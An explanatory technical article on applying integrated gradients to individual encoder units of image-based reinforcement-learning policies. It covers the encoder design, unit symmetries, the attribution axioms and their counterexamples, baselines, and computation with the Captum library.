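# Integrated gradients for explaining encoder features in visual control policies

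## Image-based control policies and the units of their encoders

A visual control policy is a trained function that maps camera images to the actions of a robot or simulated agent. It usually has two parts. The encoder turns an image into a short vector of numbers, and the policy head turns this vector into an action, such as a force on a joint. Each number in the vector is a unit, which papers also call a feature or a dimension of the representation. Integrated gradients divides the value of one unit among the pixels of the image. Researchers draw the result over the image as a heat map to show which parts of the scene the unit depends on. How much they can learn about the policy from this map depends partly on what a unit is and how the encoder produces it.

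### From image to action

*Conditional Mutual Information for Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Dunion, McInroe and colleagues, 2023) writes the two stages as $z = f(o)$ and $a \sim \pi(z)$. The encoder $f$ maps the image $o$ to a vector $z$ that is far shorter than the list of pixel values. The policy head $\pi$ maps $z$ to a probability distribution from which the agent draws its action $a$. In reinforcement learning, the agent receives numerical rewards as it acts, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to raise the total reward. In imitation learning, the algorithm adjusts the weights until the policy's actions resemble those of a demonstrator.

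Several papers in this area use the same small encoder, which makes it a convenient running example. Yarats, Zhang and colleagues (2019) built it for simulated control tasks in *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images*, with an output vector of 50 units. Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus (2020) reused it in *Image Augmentation Is All You Need*, and Dunion and Albrecht (2024) reused it for simulated robot arms in *Multi-view Disentanglement for Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Cameras*. Dunion and colleagues had widened the vector to 56 units in 2023.

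The encoder takes a colour image of 84 by 84 pixels with three values per pixel, or 21,168 numbers. Its first four layers are convolutional, meaning that each slides a small window of weights, here 3 by 3, across its input and computes a weighted sum at each position. Each layer has 32 different sets of weights, which produce 32 output grids, or channels. The first layer moves its window two pixels at a time, and the other three move theirs one position at a time. A ReLU between the layers applies the function $\max(0, x)$, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

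Without padding at the borders, the grid shrinks from 84 positions a side to 41, 39, 37 and finally 35, which leaves 35 × 35 × 32 = 39,200 numbers. Each number depends on a patch of 15 by 15 pixels, so it is easy to tell which part of the image it comes from. The next layer is linear, and each of its outputs is a weighted sum of all 39,200 numbers. From that layer on, any unit may depend on any part of the image, and finding out which part takes a separate calculation.

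Two steps remain. Layer normalisation, in the form that *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives, takes the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the layer's outputs for one image and replaces each output $x_j$ with

$$y_j = \gamma_j \frac{x_j - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta_j,$$

where $\gamma_j$ and $\beta_j$ are a scale and a shift that training sets separately for each unit. The tanh function then squeezes $y_j$ into the range from −1 to 1. Its graph is an S-shaped curve that passes through zero, runs almost straight near it and flattens towards both ends. The result is the unit's value. In the version of Dunion and colleagues, a policy head of two layers, with 1,024 numbers between them, does the rest.

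Encoders of this type are still in use. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) specifies nearly the same stack of layers for 84 by 84 images, but uses larger steps between window positions and replaces both ReLU and tanh with ELU. The ELU function flattens out only on the negative side.

A single image of a swinging pole shows where the pole is but not which way it is moving, so the policy often receives a frame stack, several consecutive images that enter the encoder together. Yarats and colleagues stack three frames, tripling the input to 63,504 numbers, so that the network can work out velocity and acceleration. Dunion and Albrecht use three frames for one set of robot tasks and a single frame for another. In the method that Dunion and colleagues propose, the encoder processes each frame alone, and the policy head receives the vectors of three frames side by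 side, 168 numbers in total. This choice affects pixel attributions because a unit computed from a frame stack may depend on a change between two images, and its attributions spread over all three, whereas a unit computed from one frame cannot directly carry velocity.

The calculation linking units to pixels starts with the gradient. For one unit and one image, the gradient has an entry for each input value, giving the rate at which the unit would change if that value rose slightly and the others stayed fixed. Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions*, the documentation of a widely used software library for attribution, describes these entries as the coefficients of a linear approximation to the network around the image. Because the approximation is local, the gradient can be small even when the scene as a whole strongly determined the unit's value. A ReLU has a slope of exactly zero when its input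 is negative, and a tanh unit at 0.99 has a slope of about 0.02, so a unit near either end of its range barely reacts to small changes in any pixel.

### Why a unit is harder to interpret than a class score

Most attribution methods were developed for classifiers, whose outputs have names. If an image network returns a score for "zebra", a user knows what a high score means before asking which pixels produced it. *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) gives the example of a model with two outputs, a patient's risk of dying of prostate cancer with treatment and without it. A user can ask what drove either output or the difference between them. An encoder's outputs have no such labels, and the paper points out that nobody has a principled way to choose which one to explain.

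Even a unit's position in the vector is arbitrary. If the units are reordered and the weights applied to them are reordered to match, the network computes the same function, as *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) shows for a two-layer network. Unit 17 in one training run therefore has no particular relation to unit 17 in another.

The sign of a tanh unit is also arbitrary. Because $\tanh(-x) = -\tanh(x)$, reversing the signs of the unit and of every weight applied to it leaves the network's output unchanged. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) lists this sign flip among the standard symmetries of such networks. In the running encoder, it is enough to reverse the signs of $\gamma_j$, $\beta_j$ and the weights that take the unit as input. If a unit is +0.8 for a long pole and −0.8 for a short one, another policy can have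 these values exchanged and act identically. A heat map with positive attributions in red and negative ones in blue would swap its colours between the two policies. More data about the policy's behaviour does not determine the sign, because *Full Rank and Stable Sampling of tanh Networks* (2026) proves that evaluations of a suitable tanh network can identify its parameters only up to the order and signs of its hidden neurons. An encoder that ends in ELU lacks this symmetry because $\mathrm{ELU}(-x)$ does not generally equal $-\mathrm{ELU}(x)$.

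When an encoder ends in a ReLU, a value of zero can naturally be read as inactivity, and Crabbé and van der Schaar rely on this reading. Zero has no such meaning for a tanh unit after layer normalisation. The unit's value is zero when $x_j = \mu - \beta_j\sigma/\gamma_j$, a point that depends on the mean and spread of the layer's weighted sums for that image. A unit that tracks the position of a cart might well be zero when the cart is in full view at the middle of its rail. Because $\mu$ and $\sigma$ come from the whole layer, a change in the scene that affects only the other weighted sums can still change this unit's value.

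The vector as a whole still contains information about the scene. Yarats and colleagues froze a trained encoder and fitted a linear map from its 50 units to the true state of a simulated running cheetah, which has 8 position and 9 velocity coordinates. The fitted values followed the true ones closely when the encoder had been trained with an added image-reconstruction task, but were much worse when it had been trained on reward alone. Because a linear map can use all 50 units to predict each coordinate, the result shows that the vector contains information about the cheetah's posture, but not what any single unit contributes.

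### Why researchers want to know what one unit depends on

Examining single units is most clearly useful when two properties of the scene are correlated during training. A cartpole is a cart on a rail with a hinged pole on top, which the agent has to swing upright. Dunion and colleagues trained agents on two versions with different poles, coloured so that pole length and colour matched with probability 0.95. The two versions need different control, and an agent can tell them apart by the length of the pole or, most of the time, by its colour. As Agents Lab's *Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning* explains, an agent that relies on colour fails once the correlation no longer holds. If one unit responds to both length and colour, repainting the pole changes the value that the policy head would have to use to infer length. Someone who found such a unit in the encoder would know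 about this risk before the colours changed.

To address this, Dunion and colleagues pursue a disentangled representation, in which different units, or groups of units, carry different properties of the scene. Klein, Carvalho and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Explainability of Disentangled Representations using Multipath-Attribution Mappings*, define disentanglement strictly, requiring each unit to respond to changes in only one of the factors that generated the image and to stay constant when the others change. This is hard to achieve when factors are correlated, as length and colour are in the training images, because many training methods push the units towards statistical independence. It is also hard to measure. Dunion and colleagues note that existing disentanglement scores assume independent factors, so they visualised single units instead.

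Those pictures are made from attributions. An attribution is the signed share of an output's change that a method assigns to one input value. If the output is a unit and the inputs are pixels, each pixel value gets one attribution, and an image that uses brightness or colour to show how much each pixel received is called a saliency map. *Explaining, Evaluating and Enhancing Neural Networks' Learned Representations* (2022) treats each component of the vector as a separate output and computes a map for it, but notes that other applications commonly have hundreds or thousands of components, too many for anyone to look at every map. Looking at every map is feasible with 50 or 56 components, and Dunion and colleagues print the complete set for two encoders.

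In cartpole, the pole's colour and length occupy the same pixels, so a saliency map that highlights the pole could reflect a unit that encodes length, colour or a mix of both. Klein and colleagues illustrate this limitation with a red circle, whose colour and size are hard to tell apart in pixel space.

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested a related idea, that disentangled units would have distinct maps. They trained encoders on images of handwritten digits and on images of simple shapes that differ in position and scale, 120 encoders for each dataset, with three strengths of a training penalty that encourages disentanglement. They then computed a map for every unit with a method related to integrated gradients and measured how strongly the maps of different units correlated. If disentanglement separated the maps, this correlation should have fallen as the penalty grew. It fell slightly on the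 digits (a rank correlation of −0.15 with the penalty) and rose on the shapes (0.43). Their explanation is that an encoder can obtain both the position and the scale of a shape from its edges, even though the two properties are different. These encoders were trained on still images without a control task, but the explanation applies easily to images of a pole too.

### Three questions about pixels, units and actions

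A policy with an encoder in the middle raises three attribution questions, which are easy to confuse when discussing saliency maps. Captum's documentation and Klein and colleagues both distinguish the three but use different names for them.

| Question | Name in Captum | Name in Klein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Which pixels move a unit? | neuron attribution | image-into-latent |
| Which units move the action? | layer attribution | latent-into-prediction |
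| Which pixels move the action? | primary attribution | image-into-prediction |

The computation barely differs between them. *Captum* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2020) describes the neuron and layer variants as, in most cases, slight modifications of the primary one. For the second and third questions, users must also say which part of the action they mean, since a cartpole has one control value but the simulated cheetah has six.

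For gradients, the chain rule connects the three answers:

$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial x_i} = \sum_j \frac{\partial a}{\partial z_j}\,\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x_i}.$$

The left side is the effect of pixel $i$ on the action $a$. Each term on the right multiplies the effect of unit $z_j$ on the action by the effect of the pixel on that unit. A pixel can strongly affect a unit without changing the action, either because the policy head gives that unit no weight or because the effects through several units cancel.

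The policy head probably does not use some units, or parts of them. In the design of Yarats and colleagues, the convolutional layers receive no training signal from the policy head. They are trained through a critic, which estimates future reward, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from the vector. Because the decoder has to rebuild the scenery as well as the robot, the encoder can retain details that do not affect any action.

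Klein and colleagues found a case of this kind in a classifier for retinal scans. Many scans have cut edges that can identify the patient, so the classifier could guess the diagnosis from them without using the tissue. The map from pixels to diagnosis put some weight at the top and bottom of the image, which suggested that the classifier was using the cuts. One unit did encode the cut edges, but two others, which followed the brightness and curvature of a layer of the retina, had the most influence on the diagnosis. Klein and colleagues concluded that the classifier did not use the cuts. They call this way of finding shortcuts qualitative and dependent on human interpretation, and the cuts also appeared faintly in another unit, so the conclusion is plausible but not firm. A map of the first unit alone would not have shown how little the diagnosis depended on the cut edges.

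In robot control, Dunion and colleagues (2023) answer only the first question with their maps, while Dunion and Albrecht combine the first two. The latter attribute each unit to the pixels and the policy's output to the units, multiply the two attributions, and sum the absolute values over the units. The multiplication removes units that the policy head ignores. Because the sum uses absolute values, contributions that cancel in the action add up in the map, so a pixel can appear bright even though its net effect on the action is close to zero.

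## How integrated gradients divides a unit's output among pixels

A unit's gradient describes how its output would respond to small changes around one image. Integrated gradients (IG) covers a larger change, from a reference image called the baseline to the image of interest. It averages the unit's gradients along the straight line between the two images and gives each pixel value a share of the total change in output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the method and applied it to the prediction scores of networks that process images, text and molecules, but the calculation works for any single number that a network computes, including the output of an encoder unit.

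### The formula and completeness

Let $x$ be the image, written as a list of pixel values $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and let $x'$ be the baseline, a list of the same length. If $z_j(x)$ is the value of unit $j$, the attribution of that unit to pixel value $i$ is

$$A_{ij} = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)\,d\alpha .$$

As $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1, the blend $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ changes from the baseline to the image. With a black baseline, the blend at $\alpha = 0.3$ is the image with every pixel value scaled to 30%. The derivative is the slope of the unit's output with respect to pixel value $i$ at that blend, so the integral is the average slope along the line. The factor in front is the change in that pixel value from the baseline to the image. Software approximates the integral with a sum, usually over 20 to 300 blends.

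The attributions add up to the unit's total change, a property called completeness. To see why, let $g(\alpha)$ be the unit's value at the blend for $\alpha$. Each pixel value moves along the line at the constant rate $x_i - x'_i$, so by the chain rule

$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_{i=1}^n (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr).$$

The fundamental theorem of calculus states that the integral of $g'$ from 0 to 1 is $g(1) - g(0)$. Integrating the sum term by term therefore gives

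$$\sum_{i=1}^n A_{ij} = z_j(x) - z_j(x').$$

If a unit outputs 0.4 for the image and 0.7 for the baseline, its attributions sum to −0.3, even though its output for the image is positive. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output close to zero, because the attributions then sum to roughly the output for the image. This makes sense for a class score, where a value near zero means no evidence for the class. Zero has no such meaning for a tanh unit, so its map is best understood as dividing the difference between its outputs for the image and the baseline.

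The derivation assumes that the unit's output has a derivative everywhere along the line, but a ReLU has none at zero. Sundararajan and colleagues required only that the network be continuous and have derivatives almost everywhere, that is, outside a set of zero volume. In *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, Lerma and Lucas (2021) pointed out that this is not enough. The Cantor staircase is a continuous curve that climbs from 0 to 1 but has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so integrating its slope gives 0 instead of 1. Lerma and Lucas's corrected proof requires a derivative at almost every point of the line itself. It also requires a limit on how fast the output can change, which ordinary networks satisfy on a bounded range of inputs.

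That second condition can fail. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that $\max(x_1, x_2)$ has no derivative anywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so IG is undefined there. Software that sets a ReLU's slope at zero to 0 still returns attributions, but they depend on how the network computes the maximum. They are (0, 1) for $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + x_2$ and (1, 0) for $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) + x_1$. Such exact ties along a whole line should be rare in a trained encoder. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that when the line avoids them, the attributions are the limit of those for a smoothed copy of the network.

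### A saturated unit

Consider a unit that depends on two pixel values, $z = \tanh(x_1 + 2x_2)$, with the image at (1, 1) and the baseline at (0, 0). From baseline to image, its value rises from 0 to $\tanh 3 \approx 0.995$, close to its maximum, where the slope of the tanh is only about 0.0099. Gradient times input, a simpler attribution method, multiplies each pixel value by its gradient at the image. This gives 0.010 for $x_1$ and 0.020 for $x_2$, which together account for only about 3% of the unit's value because the gradient at the image contains no information about how the unit reached 0.995.

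IG includes the earlier part of the rise. At the blend $(\alpha, \alpha)$ the unit equals $\tanh(3\alpha)$, so

$$A_1 = \int_0^1 \bigl(1 - \tanh^2(3\alpha)\bigr)\,d\alpha = \frac{\tanh 3}{3} \approx 0.332, \qquad A_2 = \frac{2\tanh 3}{3} \approx 0.663 .$$

These sum to 0.995, as completeness requires. Most of the change happens near the start of the line. The unit reaches half its final value at $\alpha \approx 0.18$, and by $\alpha = 2/3$ the slope has fallen to 7% of its starting value. When a unit saturates like this and the baseline is black, its map mainly reflects how the encoder responds to much darker versions of the image.

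### The axioms, applied to a unit

Sundararajan and colleagues justified the method with axioms, properties they thought an attribution method should have. They used axioms because they found no experiment that could distinguish errors in an attribution method from errors in the network, or from the effects of feeding it unnatural images.

Sensitivity requires that if an image differs from the baseline in a single pixel value and the unit's value differs too, that pixel value receives a nonzero attribution. The gradient violates this for $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ and is flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, whereas IG from a baseline of 0 gives an attribution of 1. IG always satisfies sensitivity because every unchanged pixel value has $x_i - x'_i = 0$ and so gets zero attribution. By completeness, the pixel value that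 changed then receives the whole change in the unit's value.

Implementation invariance requires that if two encoders compute the same value of unit $j$ for every image, their attributions for that unit are equal. IG satisfies this because it uses only the derivatives of the function from pixels to unit. For example, reordering the 32 channels of a convolutional layer, along with the weights that use them, leaves the attribution map unchanged. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass contributions backwards through the layers, can return different attributions for the same function. The guarantee applies only to the unit's function, so flipping the sign of a tanh unit flips the sign of its attributions even if the policy acts as before.

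Integrated gradients is linear, so the attributions for a weighted sum of two units are the weighted sum of their attributions. In the linear fit of Yarats and colleagues, for example, the attributions for one predicted coordinate of the cheetah would be a weighted sum of the 50 unit maps. The maps can be combined in the same way for the weighted sums in the first layer of a policy head, but not for anything after the next ReLU.

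The dummy axiom, which Sundararajan and colleagues call sensitivity(b), requires zero attribution for any pixel value that never affects the unit. In the running encoder, the first layer moves in steps of two, so its last window covers pixels 81 to 83 of 84, and the final row and column never enter the network. Every unit's map is therefore zero there. A zero does not prove that the unit ignores a pixel value, because a value that matches the baseline also receives zero, however strongly the unit depends on it.

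Symmetry applies to two pixel values that can be swapped in every image without changing the unit's output. If the two values are equal in the image and equal in the baseline, their attributions must be equal. This rarely matters for a trained encoder, because its linear layer has separate weights for each position, so two pixel values are unlikely to be exactly interchangeable.

### Sharing a cost

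The formula comes from economics. Suppose several users share a facility whose cost depends on how much each demands. Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley's 1974 method raises all demands from zero in fixed proportions and charges each user their demand multiplied by the average marginal cost along the way. IG uses the same formula, with pixel values as the demands, the baseline as zero demand, the unit's value as the cost, and each pixel's attribution as the charge.

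Another rule, Shapley-Shubik, raises one demand at a time from zero to its full level, records how much the cost changes at each step, and averages these changes over every order of users. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, connect the two rules by dividing the change in each input into many small steps and applying the Shapley calculation to the steps. As the steps shrink, nearly all random orders give paths close to the straight line, and for a smooth function the result approaches IG.

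IG and Shapley-Shubik can still give different attributions. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), $x_1$ is always the smaller value along the straight line, so IG attributes the whole change of 1 to $x_1$ and nothing to $x_2$. Under Shapley-Shubik, the minimum stays at zero until both inputs have risen, so whichever input rises second receives the full 1, and averaging over the two orders gives each input 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. A pixel with zero IG attribution on a map can still affect the output, just as lowering $x_2$ from 3 to 0 in this example would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

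For the tanh unit above, Shapley-Shubik gives 0.396 and 0.599, while IG gives 0.332 and 0.663. Both pairs sum to 0.995, but only IG preserves the 1:2 ratio of the weights. Sundararajan and Najmi find the same pattern for $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at (5, 1), where IG gives 180 and 36, in proportion to the inputs, and Shapley-Shubik gives 170 and 46. *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022) discusses conditions under which the two rules agree.

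IG has practical advantages for images. The 21,168 pixel values in a single frame can be ordered in far too many ways to enumerate, and even one order requires running the encoder once per pixel value. Switching pixels one by one also produces images that are partly black and partly normal, which the encoder has probably never seen. With a black baseline, IG's blends are at least recognisable as darker copies of the image.

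### The uniqueness claim and its counterexamples

The straight line is one of many paths from the baseline to the image. For a path $\gamma(\alpha)$ with $\gamma(0) = x'$ and $\gamma(1) = x$, the corresponding path method attributes

$$A_{ij}^{\gamma} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x_i}\bigl(\gamma(\alpha)\bigr)\,\gamma_i'(\alpha)\,d\alpha$$

to pixel value $i$. Completeness holds for every such path by the same argument as before, although the division among the pixels depends on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues argued for the straight line in two steps. They claimed that path methods are the only methods with completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance, and that IG is the only path method that preserves symmetry. They acknowledged that averages over several paths, such as Shapley-Shubik, satisfy the axioms too.

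They based the first claim on Eric Friedman's 2004 theorem about cost sharing. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, showed that the theorem does not apply to networks. In Friedman's setting, higher demand never lowers the cost, and no user pays a negative share. In a network, a unit's value can fall as a pixel brightens, so its attributions must be allowed to be negative, which admits methods that Friedman's assumptions exclude.

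Their counterexample uses $x_1x_2$ and a path from the baseline (0, 0) through (0, 1) and (1, 1) to the input (1, 0). On the middle stretch, $x_1$ rises while $x_2 = 1$, which gives $x_1$ an attribution of 1. On the last stretch, $x_2$ falls while $x_1 = 1$, which gives $x_2$ an attribution of −1. The four properties hold, but $x_2$ receives a nonzero attribution even though it is 0 at both ends. Friedman's theorem covers only monotone paths, on which no input reverses direction. For a function that never decreases, as here, an average over such paths cannot produce a negative attribution.

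Lerma and Lucas refuted the second claim. Symmetry requires two interchangeable variables to stay equal along the path only if they are equal at both the baseline and the input. Otherwise the path may bend. For $x_1x_2$ between (0, 0) and (1, 0.5), one of their curved paths gives attributions of about 0.229 and 0.271, while the straight line gives 0.25 to each variable. They call their counterexample artificial and still recommend the straight line for its simplicity.

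### The repaired characterisations

Lundstrom and colleagues fixed the first step with an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. If moving any pixel value from its baseline towards its value in the image never lowers the unit's output, no pixel value may receive a negative attribution. Together with completeness, linearity and dummy, this axiom limits the possible methods to averages over monotone paths. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn then proved several results that single out IG.

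| Starting point | Further properties that leave only IG |
|---|---|
| Methods that use one monotone path | Symmetry and affine scale invariance |
| All methods with a baseline | Completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance and proportionality |
| All methods with a baseline | Completeness, linearity, dummy and symmetric monotonicity, with an additional condition for ReLU networks |
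| Methods for smooth (analytic) functions | A fixed rule for products of powers, and continuity under Taylor approximation |

Affine scale invariance means that changing the units of an input does not change its attribution. This is reasonable for pixels because an encoder that takes values from 0 to 255 should have the same attribution map as an equivalent one that takes values from 0 to 1, provided that the baseline is converted too. The axiom also requires a method to use the same shape of path for every image and baseline, stretched to fit, which rules out the curves of Lerma and Lucas. Restricting a method to a single path is harder to justify as a principle. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn motivate it by the computation needed to average over many paths.

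Proportionality requires each attribution to be proportional to the input's value when the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero. Together with affine scale invariance, this axiom explains the 1:2 split in the tanh example. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that proportionality looks more sensible for dividing the return on an investment than for explaining a network. Symmetric monotonicity requires that if one input's slope is never greater than another's, its attribution per unit of change in the input is not greater either, even when the two inputs belong to different functions.

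Under the rule for products of powers, IG with a baseline of zero gives $x_1$ 100/101 of the output of $x_1^{100}x_2$, because $x_1$ is 100 of the product's 101 factors. Shapley-Shubik gives each input half. The IG division seems fairer here, but it is hard to say whether that holds for a unit whose formula nobody can write down. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think it unlikely that one attribution method is best for every purpose.

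Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* that, once the path is fixed, the path integral is the only way to divide the change in output that satisfies their axioms. The axioms include completeness, linearity and a dummy property, and they require that an input's attribution depend only on its own contributions along the path. The theorem leaves open which path to use.

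Several recent methods use curved paths and keep many of the same properties. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) says that symmetry is the only one of IG's main axioms that changing the path may break. *IG2* (2024) claims completeness, dummy, implementation invariance and symmetry for its own path, and *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) keeps most but not all of the axioms. Sources disagree about *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021), which adapts its path to the network's gradients. The paper includes a proof that the method preserves symmetry, but Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list it as losing that property. The proof is persuasive because interchangeable inputs that start equal also have equal gradients and therefore move together. However, a path that adapts to the network may break linearity, since two units and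 their sum may each have a different path.

### From a unit to the action

All of these results apply to a single unit, because the encoder up to unit $j$ is a function from pixels to one number. A related calculation measures how much of a change in the action passes through that unit. Let $a$ be one component of the action, computed by the policy head from the vector $z$. Lundstrom and colleagues describe the part of the attribution to pixel value $i$ that flows through neuron $j$, which for an encoder unit is

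$$C_{ij} = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial a}{\partial z_j}\,\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha ,$$

with both derivatives taken at the blend for $\alpha$. Summing over the units gives the IG attribution of the action to pixel value $i$. Summing over the pixels gives the unit's conductance, its share of the change in the action. The sum over both is the action at the image minus the action at the baseline. If the policy head ignores a unit, its conductance is zero however vivid its own map is.

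Dunion and Albrecht compute the two attributions separately and discard the signs, so their combined maps may not sum to the change in the action. The formula for $C_{ij}$ preserves completeness because it multiplies the two slopes at each point on the line before averaging.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, had already described attribution to an internal layer as a path integral. While the image moves in a straight line through pixel space, the vector of units traces a curve, and a unit's attribution is an integral along that curve. Individual units may rise and fall, so the curve is often not monotone. Lundstrom and colleagues take this as evidence that non-monotone paths are useful, even though they cause problems for the uniqueness theorems. It also means that a unit with the same value for the image and the baseline can have a nonzero conductance.

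Lundstrom and colleagues tested a regional version on ResNet-152, a large image classifier. They took a picture of two traffic lights, drew a box around the right one and ranked the neurons of a convolutional layer by the sum of their $C_{ij}$ over the pixels in the box. Setting the top 1% of neurons to zero moved the attributions to the left light and raised the classifier's confidence from 0.981 to 0.996. Setting the top 1% by whole-image conductance to zero instead scattered the attributions and lowered the confidence to 0.939. The regional ranking thus found neurons tied to one part of the picture. The test would have to be changed for the running encoder, because setting one of its tanh units to zero does not make it inactive.

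### What the axioms leave open

Every axiom is stated for a given baseline. For the unit $z = \tanh(x_1 + 2x_2)$ and the image (1, 1), a baseline of (0, 0) gives attributions of 0.332 and 0.663. With a baseline of (1, 0), only $x_2$ changes along the line, so the attributions are 0 and $\tanh 3 - \tanh 1 \approx 0.233$. Both sets of attributions satisfy all the axioms.

Sarpong and Commey make the same point with $x_1x_2$ at (1, 1), where the attributions are (1/2, 1/2) from (0, 0) and (0, 1) from (1, 0). They treat both results as correct, but for different comparisons. They add that each characterisation of IG fixes the class of methods and the path in advance, and they cite an impossibility result for attribution methods in general. However, in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*, Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020) suggest that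 the need for a fixed baseline may be a "fundamental flaw" of IG, because there may be no baseline that both suits every input and stays close to the data.

The baseline determines which change in an encoder unit's output the attributions divide among pixels. If the baseline is a black image, they divide the change in output from the black image to the full scene. If it is the same scene with a shorter pole, they divide the change caused by the difference in pole length, and pixels that are identical in both images receive zero.

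## Computing the attributions for a trained encoder

The IG integral has no exact formula for most encoders, so software approximates it with a weighted sum of gradients at a limited number of points between the baseline and the image. The result depends on the number of points, where they lie and what zero means in the encoder's input. The usual settings come from work on classifiers, and layer normalisation can make them unreliable for an encoder unit.

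### The steps of the calculation

Sundararajan and colleagues use $m$ equally spaced points:

$$\hat A_{ij} = (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x_i}\Bigl(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\Bigr).$$

This is a right-hand sum. It takes the gradient at the right end of each of $m$ equal intervals, so it includes the image but not the baseline. The whole calculation has six steps:

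1. Choose a unit $j$ and run the encoder on the image and the baseline to get $z_j(x)$ and $z_j(x')$.
2. Make the $m$ blends of baseline and image.
3. Run the encoder on each blend and compute the gradient of unit $j$ with respect to every pixel value.
4. Average the gradients.
5. Multiply the average for each pixel value by $x_i - x'_i$.
6. Add up the attributions and compare the total with $z_j(x) - z_j(x')$. The difference is the completeness gap.

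The first step needs care because a policy's code can contain more than one encoder. *DrQ*, the published code for *Image Augmentation Is All You Need* (Yarats, Kostrikov and Fergus, 2020), gives the policy and the critic an encoder each. The two encoders share convolutional weights but have separate linear layers, so unit 17 in one is a different feature from unit 17 in the other. The code also has an option that blocks gradients between the convolutional layers and the linear layer during training, and no gradient reaches the pixels while this option is on.

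Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value. They advise developers to check the total each time and add steps if the error is larger. They needed 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation network because, they say, it was highly nonlinear.

### Captum's settings

The Captum library by default uses a zero baseline and 50 points placed by Gauss-Legendre quadrature, according to its *Integrated Gradients* documentation. This rule sets the points and their weights together, so that a 50-point sum is exact for any polynomial up to degree 99. The points are closer together near both ends of the line from the baseline to the image. The first lies 0.06% of the way along, whereas a right-hand sum starts at 2%. Captum also offers left, right, middle and trapezoidal sums, and its guide describes Gauss-Legendre as the fastest of the five to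 converge.

Captum has a separate function for attributing a unit inside a larger network. Its *Neuron Attribution* page describes this function as equivalent to ordinary IG with that unit as the output, but the function has no option to return the completeness gap. Passing the encoder itself to the ordinary function, with the unit's index as the target, is therefore better, because that function returns the gap on request. If a range of units is selected, the neuron function returns a single map for their sum, in which opposite attributions cancel.

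### Pixel scaling and frame stacks

Captum's zero baseline is black only if zero represents black in the input array. In *DrQ*, Yarats and colleagues pass pixel values from 0 to 255 to the encoder, which divides them by 255, so zero is black. Other pipelines subtract an average colour before the image reaches the network, so zero represents that colour. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) uses a zero baseline with image classifiers and shows it as a grey image in an illustration. To get a black baseline in such a pipeline, one can preprocess a black image in the same way and pass the result as the baseline. If preprocessing maps 0 to 255 onto −0.5 to 0.5, every value of the black baseline is −0.5.

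Some encoder code accepts either brightness scale by dividing by 255 only when the largest value in the batch is above 1. If the blends enter one at a time, a blend at 0.3% brightness has no value above 1, so the code leaves it undivided and the encoder treats it as an image at 77% brightness. Dividing the images before the calculation starts avoids this problem. The blends also have to stay in floating point, because rounding to whole grey levels would turn the darkest ones black.

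With a frame stack, IG interpolates all the frames together between the baseline and the input. *DrQ* joins three colour frames into nine values per pixel position, and a zero baseline makes all three frames black. Towards the baseline, the differences between frames, which carry the motion, shrink along with the brightness. IG returns nine attributions per position, and summing the three colour values within each frame gives one map per frame. Completeness holds only for the three maps together. At the start of an episode, the code fills the stack with three copies of the first image, but the three maps can still differ because the encoder has separate weights for each place in the stack. The encoder of Dunion and colleagues processes frames one at a time, so each unit has one map.

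### Computing cost

Each point on the line requires one forward pass through the encoder and one backward pass for the gradient. In *Non-Uniform Interpolation in Integrated Gradients for Low-Latency Explainable-AI*, Bhat and Raychowdhury (2023) estimate that IG for classifiers takes 50 to 1,000 times as much computation as the output alone.

Explaining a whole encoder takes one gradient per unit at each step. The encoder of Dunion and colleagues has 56 units, so 50 steps take 56 × 50 = 2,800 gradients per image, and 300 steps take 16,800. At 50 steps, a recording of 1,000 images takes 2.8 million. Calling Captum separately for each unit also runs the same 50 forward passes 56 times per image, although one set could be reused for all the units. Someone who wants to explain only a fixed weighted sum of units, such as a fitted estimate of the cart's position, can attribute that sum directly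 with 50 gradients per image.

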